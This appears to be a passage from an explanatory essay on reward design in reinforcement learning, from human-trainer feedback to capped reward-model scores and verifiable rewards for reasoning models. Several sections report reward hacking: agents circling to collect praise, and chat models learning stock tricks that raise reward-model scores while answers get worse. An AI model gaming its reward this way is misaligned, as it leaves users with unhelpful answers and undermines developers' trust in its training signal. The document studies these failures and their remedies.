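Elfwing and Seymour (2017) kept punishment as a training signal but gave it a channel of its own. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns two values for each action. One is the usual prediction of reward, which assumes that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. The other predicts punishment, and it assumes that the agent will make the most painful choice at every later step. The agent then picks actions by a weighted combination:

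score = w × reward value − (1 − w) × punishment value

In an ordinary grid where the agent never slips, a square next to a pit is as good as any other, because an agent that has learned to avoid the pit won't step into it. MaxPain gives the step into the pit a punishment value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the move to the neighbouring square has a punishment value of 0.9, and the move before that has 0.81. The agent therefore has a reason to turn away before it reaches the edge. Elfwing and Seymour reported safer behaviour early in training, in a grid world and in a version of MountainCar.

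The weight w replaces the size of the penalty, so the designer still has to decide how much reward is worth a given danger. MaxPain also assumes the most painful choice will be made, so a narrow but perfectly safe path looks nearly as bad as the pit beside it. It would therefore have the same trouble as intrinsic fear on a two-lane road.

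## People as the source of reward, from good to bad on a slider

In every case so far, a program computed the reward. A person can also watch an agent and score its actions as it goes, which helps when nobody knows how to express the task as a formula. What the agent learns then depends on what people mean by their scores, and they often mean something the algorithm wasn't designed for.

### Training a robot to bake a cake

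Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied reward from people using a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that has to mix flour and eggs in a bowl with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up or put down an object, and use one object on another. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible situations. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give a reward of −1 and end the episode.

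The player trains Sophie by dragging the mouse up for a green bar (good) or down for a red one (bad). The bar's direction and length set a reward between −1 and 1. Sophie learns from these rewards by Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3. The discount factor is 0.75, so a reward eight steps away counts for about a tenth of its size. Players can also click on an object to show that a reward is about it. The algorithm does not use this information, but the researchers recorded it to learn what people were trying to tell the robot.

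Eighteen people took part, and each earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one managed to teach the task. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have felt that it ignored their criticism. A bad score lowers one of a Q-learning agent's estimates, which makes a visible difference only when the agent is next in the same situation.

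The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players also used them as hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on a shelf gave them nothing to praise, so they must have wanted Sophie to pick it up. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

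Q-learning credits such a hint to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf, and the player sends +0.8 to the bowl. If all the estimates are still zero, the estimate for putting the flour back rises by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The player meant "take the bowl next", but the robot becomes more likely to put the flour back.

### Hints and an undo response

In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), Thomaz separated hints from feedback. Players could right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, and still used the bar for feedback. With this change, Sophie learned in fewer actions and failed less often, with both an expert trainer and ordinary players. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it was choosing between before it acted. Players then gave more hints when Sophie had many options and fewer when it had few.

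Thomaz also changed how Sophie responded to blame. She argued that praise clearly means only that the last action was good, but blame can also mean that the robot should now put things right. In the new version, a reward below −0.25 lowered the estimate as usual but also made Sophie reverse its last action if it could. It would turn back, put down what it had picked up, or pick up what it had put down. It couldn't undo an action that used one object on another.

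Thomaz compared the two versions with 97 people who played online. These are the averages per player:

| Measure | Ordinary response | Undo response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 |
| Different situations visited | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| Actions in the whole training session | 255.68 | 224.20 |

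The first four differences were statistically significant, but the last wasn't. Some of the benefit probably came from direct control. A player who saw Sophie turn towards the oven with the eggs could make it turn back at once, preventing a disaster whether or not the robot had learned anything. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from faster learning.

The praise bias may also depend on the controls. The website CogSci Summaries describes a later version of the game in which players could reward the robot itself as well as the kitchen. The numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out. Perhaps some of the earlier praise had been encouragement, and players now had another way to give it.

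*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends the idea of forward-looking feedback to a humanoid robot called Nexi. It adapts TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the best prediction, to accept feedback on what the robot intends to do as well as on what it has done. If a person objects in time, the robot can learn to avoid a catastrophe without causing one, unlike the danger model for cars, which needed examples of catastrophes first.

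### Circling for praise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found an even stronger praise bias in two earlier experiments, in which people trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the underpowered car out of its valley. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game, but their trainers still gave more praise than blame.

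In the imitation experiments, agents lingered because every step earned a positive reward. With human feedback, a positive total around one loop is enough, even if some steps are punished. Suppose four squares, A, B, C and D, form a ring, and the goal is next to D. The trainer gives +0.5 for each move from A to B, B to C and C to D, +1 for moving from D to the goal, and −0.8 for moving from D back to A. Each score is reasonable for its move, but one trip round the ring adds up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

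An agent at D can take the +1, which ends the episode, or keep circling. The return from circling forever is

(−0.8 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³)/(1 − γ⁴)

| Discount factor γ | Return for reaching the goal | Return for circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 17.0 |

Circling earns the higher return once γ is above about 0.89. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for turning back would have to be at least 1.43 to stop it, but the slider only goes down to −1. With a score of −1 for turning back, the trainer would also have to cut the praise for each good move to about 0.35.

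Knox and Stone first tested this with recordings of the 19 people who had trained the car. They built a model of each person's rewards and trained new agents to maximise the predicted rewards, using a range of discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. With nearly every model, the worst-performing agents received the most predicted praise.

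These people had trained agents that maximized only immediate reward (γ = 0), and they might have scored an agent differently if it also took future reward into account. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in which people recruited online trained an agent live in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves, and the trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. Each of the 42 people whose data the researchers kept trained an agent with one of five discount factors. Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was already significant.

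Trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more blame than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But after training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop whose rewards added up to a positive total. Half of the trainers who gave mostly blame also left such a loop.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

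One remedy is to use a low discount factor, as most earlier projects with human trainers had done. Knox and Stone also tried a continuing version of the task, in which an agent that reaches the goal goes back to the start and keeps collecting reward. In the four-square example, if the move to the goal puts the agent back at A, finishing the task is worth 62.7 from D at γ = 0.99, compared with 17.0 for circling.

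The researchers repeated the grid experiment this way with 107 people. Success no longer depended much on the discount factor, as long as it was below 1. Of the 19 successfully trained far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the best path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only two successfully trained agents from the other groups did, both with discount factors of at least 0.9.

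These agents could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large world. Knox and Stone therefore tested an agent that mostly updated squares near its present position. In the continuing task, it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every square. It also gained no clear advantage from the continuing version. They suspect that praise kept it near its starting point, because its value estimates started at zero, which is too low when most rewards are positive. Matignon's simulated mouse had the same problem.

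A trainer could also avoid loops by giving only negative feedback. Knox and Stone made this strategy fail by adding a pit closer to the start than the goal was, just as a large penalty per step made the agent fail in the textbook grid. In the episodic version with the pit, the agent that updated only nearby squares reached the goal more reliably than the one that planned thoroughly, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted agents for present applications, and continuing tasks for research on agents that plan ahead.

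### Payment or message?

If a learner can keep earning praise without finishing its task, the reward is mistaken only if the trainer meant the praise as something to maximize. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to test what people mean by their rewards. In their example, an owner wants a dog to follow a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds, and gives it a biscuit for each step along the path. A dog that wants as many biscuits as possible should walk back and forth and never go inside. If people intend rewards to be maximized, they should avoid creating such a loop, or cut the rewards for intermediate steps once the dog exploits it. People who use rewards to tell the dog that a step was right have no reason to do either.

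The researchers ran three sets of experiments, with feedback modelled as a number between −1 and 1. In the first, people scored individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, people taught a single dog programmed to improve over time, which showed whether they withdrew intermediate rewards as it got better. In the third, people taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward and some of which treated it as a message, so they had a chance to notice that a learner was collecting rewards and change their approach. Across all three, people strongly tended to use rewards as messages. Ho, Littman and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from two earlier experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015).

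Ho and colleagues also describe how an agent could read the messages. It considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and asks how likely the feedback would be under each:

probability of a policy ∝ prior probability × likelihood of all the feedback so far, if that policy were the target

Suppose the dog first thinks that the path and a shortcut through the garden are equally likely to be what the owner wants, and assumes that the owner gives a biscuit for 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. After one biscuit for a step on the path, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the path, and after a second they are 81 to 1. More biscuits make the dog a little surer, but it gains nothing by going back to collect them. The size of the reward matters here only as evidence, so doubling every biscuit needn't change anything.

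People also seem to expect others to read punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

The trainers in the grid experiment gave more blame when their agents planned far ahead, so people have some sense of how a learner responds. But the trainers adjusted the overall balance of praise and blame, while removing a loop requires finding the particular rewards that add up to more than zero. Changing the algorithm is probably easier than teaching every trainer to do that.

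### Feedback on the current policy

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the algorithm in a different way. They found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. An owner may praise an untrained dog for a clumsy step towards the door, but frown at the same step once the dog usually does better. These two reactions are contradictory if an algorithm treats each score as a fixed property of the action.

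They are consistent if the score measures the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than what the learner does on average in that situation. Suppose an action has a value of 0.4. If the policy's average is 0.2, the advantage is +0.2, but if training raises the average to 0.6, the advantage of the same action is −0.2. COACH therefore puts the person's feedback, f, where an ordinary algorithm would put its own estimate of the advantage. In its simplest form, the update is

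new θ = θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable weights, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in situation s. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely, in proportion to the score. The algorithm doesn't add up future praise, so the agent gains nothing by going in a loop. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

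COACH still depends on people scoring actions roughly as the theory assumes. If a trainer keeps praising a mediocre action out of kindness, the policy will keep shifting towards it until the agent tries something that earns more. The players in Sophie's Kitchen also sent more rewards per action as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to tire. A score of +0.5 can therefore mean different things at different times, and may also mean different things from different people. Developers of chat models mostly avoid this problem by asking people which of two answers is better and training a reward model on the comparisons.

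## Capped preference scores in the training of chat models

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score for the answer. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use the score as the reward when they train the chat model. Each answer is one episode, and the reward comes at its end. The fitting doesn't keep the score between −1 and 1 or give zero any meaning.

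### A score with no zero and no limit

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers to the same prompt, A and B, have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With scores of 7 and 5, the probability is σ(2), about 0.88. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

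Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so scores of −93 and −95 fit the data as well as 7 and 5. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the constant added to the scores can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 6 can belong to a poor answer to one question and an excellent answer to another. The scores also have no upper limit. If everyone prefers answer A, a wider gap always fits the data better, and a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite gap.

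Preference scores have no fixed zero point, but this does no harm while the chat model trains on the raw score. Each answer is scored only once, so a shift adds the same amount to the model's reward whichever answer it gives to a prompt. The lack of a fixed zero becomes a problem once a designer caps the score. A ceiling of 5 would make all answers equal on a prompt where they score between 6 and 9, but would do nothing on a prompt where they score between 1 and 4.

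### Rising scores and worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a chat model against a small reward model and scored the answers with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

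The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The distance d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve that also rose and fell.

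*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how bad an over-trained model's answers can be. A user asks for help comparing the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and the model praises beaches, spas and horseback riding at length without comparing any prices.

### Passing the score through a sigmoid

Fu and colleagues compared ways of reshaping the score and concluded that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their experiments also support centring, which cancels the unknown shift in the score by subtracting the score of a reference answer that the starting model wrote to the same prompt.

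Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), does all of this:

reward = average of σ(score − reference score) over M reference answers

They normally used ten references per prompt, but one worked about as well. The sigmoid without any reference did much worse.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(score − reference score) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, and an answer as good as the reference gets 0.5. Doubling the number and subtracting 1 moves it to the range from −1 to 1, where 0 means the answer is no better or worse than the reference. Fu and colleagues also tried the hyperbolic tangent, a centred curve with that range, and it performed similarly.

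The table shows how much the reward grows when an answer's centred score rises by one point. (The third column belongs to the earlier method of Wang and colleagues.)

| Centred score rises | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| from −5 to −4 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| from 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With the sigmoid, the first point above the reference adds about 55 times as much reward as the sixth, which is useful because high scores are less reliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's probabilities with the judgments of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and found that the two agreed well up to about 0.8 and then diverged. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4. Beyond that point, the reward can still rise by another 0.2, out of the 0.5 available above the reference,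 so the sigmoid weakens the incentive to enter the unreliable region but doesn't remove it.

### Results against raw and clipped scores

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained with PPO. These are the results after one pass through the training prompts. The win rate is against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

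| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.4% | 1.93 |
| Clipped score | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score standardised by mean and spread | 0.1% | 1.51 |
| Score rescaled by minimum and maximum | 70.9% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 53.8% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid, centred (PAR) | 75.4% | 5.06 |

Clipping worked in Atari but failed in this test, where the bounds moved with the scores and so probably rose along with them. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score helped. A bound isn't enough on its own, though. Training with a centred, bounded curve that rose slowly at first and steeply later gave a lower win rate than PAR early on and eventually led to over-optimisation.

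Rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum achieved most of PAR's gain without flattening the highest rewards, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the rewards small. But when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate declined with rescaling and held steady with PAR.

The figures also make a cap look more useful than it is for a developer who checks the model as it trains. The model trained on the raw score reached a peak win rate of 70.5%, adjusted for answer length, and the other methods peaked at about the same level. Fu and colleagues say that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. It does give the developer much longer to stop training. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty on KL divergence also acted much like stopping early.

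### Where the cap helped little

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw score on four base models, using several training algorithms. PAR helped most with algorithms that train a value network alongside the policy, such as PPO and A2C. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the win rate ended at about 0.74 with PAR and 0.40 with the raw score. In the raw-score run, the reward model's score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, and then the score dropped to 1.7. An agent that was exploiting its reward would have kept the score high, so the final drop was a breakdown of training. Part of PAR's advantage therefore comes from small rewards keeping the value network's training stable.

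The choice between the raw score and PAR mattered much less with GRPO, an algorithm without a value network. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81 for PAR. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt and, in the version used here, divides the differences by their spread. For three answers with centred scores of 4, 5 and 6, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with the raw score, and −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00 with the sigmoid. The sigmoid shrinks the differences between the scores to less than 0.02, but dividing by the spread enlarges them again.

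DPO, which learns directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above either version of GRPO.

### A ceiling without a floor

The log-sigmoid method of Wang and colleagues uses

reward = log σ(score − reference score)

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 0 and no floor. It is almost a straight line far below the reference, so raising a terrible answer's score by one point adds nearly a full point to the reward, compared with 0.011 under the sigmoid. The method therefore puts most of the training effort into bad answers. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference high, at the level that only 15% of the starting model's answers exceed.

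They derived the formula by defining an answer as "good" when people would prefer it to the reference, and setting the reward to the logarithm of the probability that it is good. Rewards for different qualities then combine sensibly, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. If the two judgements are independent, however, the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second has a 45% chance, and the log-sigmoid rewards rank the first higher.

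In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the method beat the raw score at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced stock tricks, such as turning every answer into a list or telling the user to see a therapist. Centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. The poor result in Fu and colleagues' table is harder to explain. Their log-sigmoid model had a length-adjusted win rate of 72.2% at its peak, so the method may have delayed the decline by less than PAR did. The lack of a lower limit on the reward could also contribute, since a few terrible answers can still produce very large negative rewards.

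### Wrong rankings stay wrong

A sigmoid never changes which of two answers has the higher score. Suppose the reward model scores a jargon-filled answer 6 points above the reference and a clear answer 2 points above. After the sigmoid, the jargon-filled answer earns 0.998 and the clear one 0.881. A chat model that maximises this reward with no other constraint still learns to write jargon.

The restraint usually comes from a penalty of β times the KL divergence. With this penalty, perfect training would give each answer a probability proportional to

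(its probability in the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of jargon over the clear answer by e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Training with the sigmoid multiplies them by 3.2. If the starting model wrote the jargon a thousand times less often than the clear answer, the model trained on the capped score would still write it about 300 times less often, while the model trained on the raw score would write it almost every time.

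Raising β to 3.4 would restrain the raw score just as much in this case, but it would also weaken the effect of ordinary improvements. An answer one point above the reference would gain only a factor of 1.3 over it, compared with 10 for the sigmoid at β = 0.1. The best argument for a curve over a stronger penalty is that the curve restrains mainly the least reliable scores.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping a reward isn't enough when optimisation is too aggressive, and that optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward. It recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on how far the model may drift.

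### Real differences near the top

Sometimes the reward model correctly scores one very good answer above another. If their centred scores are 5 and 3, the sigmoid shrinks the difference from 2 to 0.04, so training does little to favour the better answer. The chat model may also learn slowly, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training progresses slowly when the model's answers all earn nearly the same reward, however accurate the reward model is.

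Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, take almost the opposite approach to the same problem. They show in a simplified model that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. If a reward model ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, strong training still gives nearly the best possible result. To make scores at the top more accurate, they have a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and turn the differences into grading criteria. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model was 34.4% with criteria drawn from four varied pairs per prompt, compared with 21.7% with criteria written from the prompt alone. A cap discards such distinctions between excellent answers, which makes sense when nobody can judge them correctly but loses useful information when someone can.

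### Confirmation and alternatives in 2026

Capping also works when the reward steers a finished model instead of training it. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a reward model influenced each word that Qwen3-8B chose. With strong steering and no bound, the share of answers that won or tied fell below 40%. A cap of 2 on the reward for each word prevented this. The cap had to be tight, so the designer still has to choose a suitable value. Fu and colleagues set PAR's upper bound at 1 and didn't explore others.

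No cap can supply information that the comparisons lack. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once log M is the smaller of the two, moving further from the starting model brings nothing, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. In their simplified mathematical model, the limit holds however a designer turns the comparisons into a reward.

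Other researchers change the training or the reward model itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training towards regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build a reward model whose scores depend less on length and style.

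The most direct alternative to capping the preference score is to target, one at a time, the tricks a model learns for raising it. Automatic checkers have replaced preference scores for much of mathematics and programming, but they don't work for counselling replies or short stories. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model on both of these tasks. With the raw score alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

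In their method, a second language model reads 32 answers every five training steps and describes any suspicious habits that the reward model seems to score highly. Each habit then lowers an answer's score by 0.5. On a counselling benchmark, the model trained on the raw score peaked at 3.69 and declined to 3.39, while the model trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Unlike the cap in Fu and colleagues' tests, the penalties therefore raised the peak as well as delaying the decline, though Baldo and colleagues compared them only with the raw score, not a capped one. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't prevent new ones.

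A habit can be penalized only once it is common enough for the second model to detect. The model must find it in answers to at least two of 16 prompts, so if a habit appears in 1% of answers, the model would detect it in at most about 4% of its inspections. The "Okay" habit spread as fast as it did with the raw score until a penalty targeted it.

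## Plus one for right and minus one for wrong in language models that reason

When a maths problem has a known solution, a short program can compare the language model's final answer with the correct one, so no reward model is needed. For a programming task, it can run the language model's code on test cases. Researchers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The score depends only on whether the result is right, so stock phrases and a flattering tone can't raise it, but a lucky guess scores as well as a sound proof.

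In each round of training, the model writes several answers to every problem, often 8 or 16. The answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. The checker marks each answer, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same mark, including the correct steps of a solution that goes wrong at the end. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical marks as 1 for right and either 0 or −1 for wrong.

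### Why the mark for wrong often makes no difference

For each group of answers to the same problem, GRPO turns the marks into advantages:

advantage = (mark − average mark in the group)/(standard deviation of the marks in the group)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right.

| Marks for right and wrong | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
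| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.50 | 0.866 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

With GRPO, it makes no difference whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1, because the advantages are identical. Scoring right answers 0.1 and wrong ones −1 would also give the same result. One pair of scores can differ from another only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the average, and the change of scale by dividing by the standard deviation.

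If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The positive and negative advantages always add up to zero. With two right answers out of eight, for example, 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.46. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

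A designer who wants to treat right and wrong unequally therefore has to change something other than the two marks. They can multiply the positive or negative advantages by a constant after normalisation, or use more than two marks, such as a third for abstaining. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from +1 and −1 but multiply each mark by a factor that is larger when the answer would change the model in a new direction. They limit the result to between −3 and 3 and then normalise it.

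The designer can also switch the normalisation off. If the rewards are then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns only from its right answers, because the wrong ones are multiplied by zero. Changing the rewards to 0 for right and −1 for wrong makes it learn only from its wrong answers.

### Right answers only or wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One version learned only from right answers, each marked +1, and another only from wrong answers, each marked −1. For comparison, they also trained the model with PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

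They scored the results with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with 5 right answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of 77%. Pass@1 is what matters to someone who asks once. Pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution at all.

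The tests were the MATH test set and two American school competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. These are the percentages for the first two:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
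| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model trained only on wrong answers scored within a point of PPO on MATH with one try. With 256 tries, it matched the untrained model, while the other trained models scored lower. Training only on right answers also improved the MATH score with one try, but that model did worse than the untrained one with four or more tries. On AMC23 with 256 tries, the untrained model and the one trained only on wrong answers solved every problem, while the one trained only on right answers solved 92.5%.

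The AIME figures need some caution. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. Zhu and colleagues also used a small KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, for PPO and GRPO but not for the two one-sided versions.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can either think at length before it answers or answer directly. They trained it in the direct mode to see whether training could bring out an ability it already had in thinking mode. On MATH, the model scored 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64 after training on wrong answers only, and 93.9% and 98.2% after GRPO. The untrained model scored 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode. These differences are too small to mean much, but training on right answers only brought no improvement and significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

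### What a single penalty does to the alternatives

Rewarding only right answers and penalizing only wrong ones have the same goal, because a model's chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1. In the simplest form of the algorithm, with unlimited answers per problem, both would also change the model in the same direction. As with the shifted rewards in earlier cases, they differ in how the model learns, here from only eight answers at a time.

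Zhu and colleagues explain it by following one update. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the model picks a token with probability π, and q is the probability of some other token it could have picked. If the answer turns out right, the update changes the scores in proportion to

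+π(1 − π) for the token it picked, and −πq for each other token.

If the answer is wrong, both signs flip. Suppose a model solving an equation can continue by factoring, substituting or guessing, and it chooses factoring. With an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, the probabilities change like this:

| Next step | Before | Factoring led to a right answer | Factoring led to a wrong answer |
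|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Substitute | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Guess | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Rewarding the model for factoring makes substituting less likely, even if substituting would also have led to the right answer. The model then factors more often, collects more rewards for it and substitutes even less, and with enough repetition it stops substituting altogether. A penalty, by contrast, makes whatever the model has just done less likely and the alternatives more likely, with the largest increase going to the one that was already most likely. The more often the model makes a particular mistake, the more often it is penalized for it.

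When the model is almost certain of a token, 1 − π is close to zero and the update is tiny, so penalizing a wrong answer does little damage to the model's ordinary grammar. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, whereas rewards continue even when all eight answers are right.

The measurements fit this account. Zhu and colleagues tracked *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell quickly when the model was trained only on right answers and stayed close to its level before training when the model was trained only on wrong ones. It was in between with PPO and GRPO.

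The example also shows the weakness of penalties. Guessing became more likely too, because a penalty doesn't indicate which alternatives are good. The method therefore depends on the model already having sensible preferences among them.

### A tenth of a point for a right answer

Zhu and colleagues then combined the two signals but gave right answers much less weight. With P(right) and P(wrong) as the model's chances of a right and a wrong answer, the new objective is to maximise

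λ × P(right) − P(wrong)

with λ (lambda) set to 0.1. In practice, a right answer scores +0.1 and a wrong one −1, without normalisation. They called the method Weighted-REINFORCE, after the simple algorithm it modifies.

On MATH, it reached 76.6% at pass@1, matching PPO, and 96.7% at pass@256. On AIME 2025, it scored 10.6% at pass@1 and 56.7% at pass@256, where it solved one more problem than training on wrong answers only. On AMC23, it missed one problem at pass@256 that the untrained model solved.

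The more important benefit may be stability. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates when the model trained only on wrong answers, but not with the weighted version. A small reward for right answers therefore seems to keep training stable, even though penalties produce most of the early improvement.

### Guessed answers and garbled text

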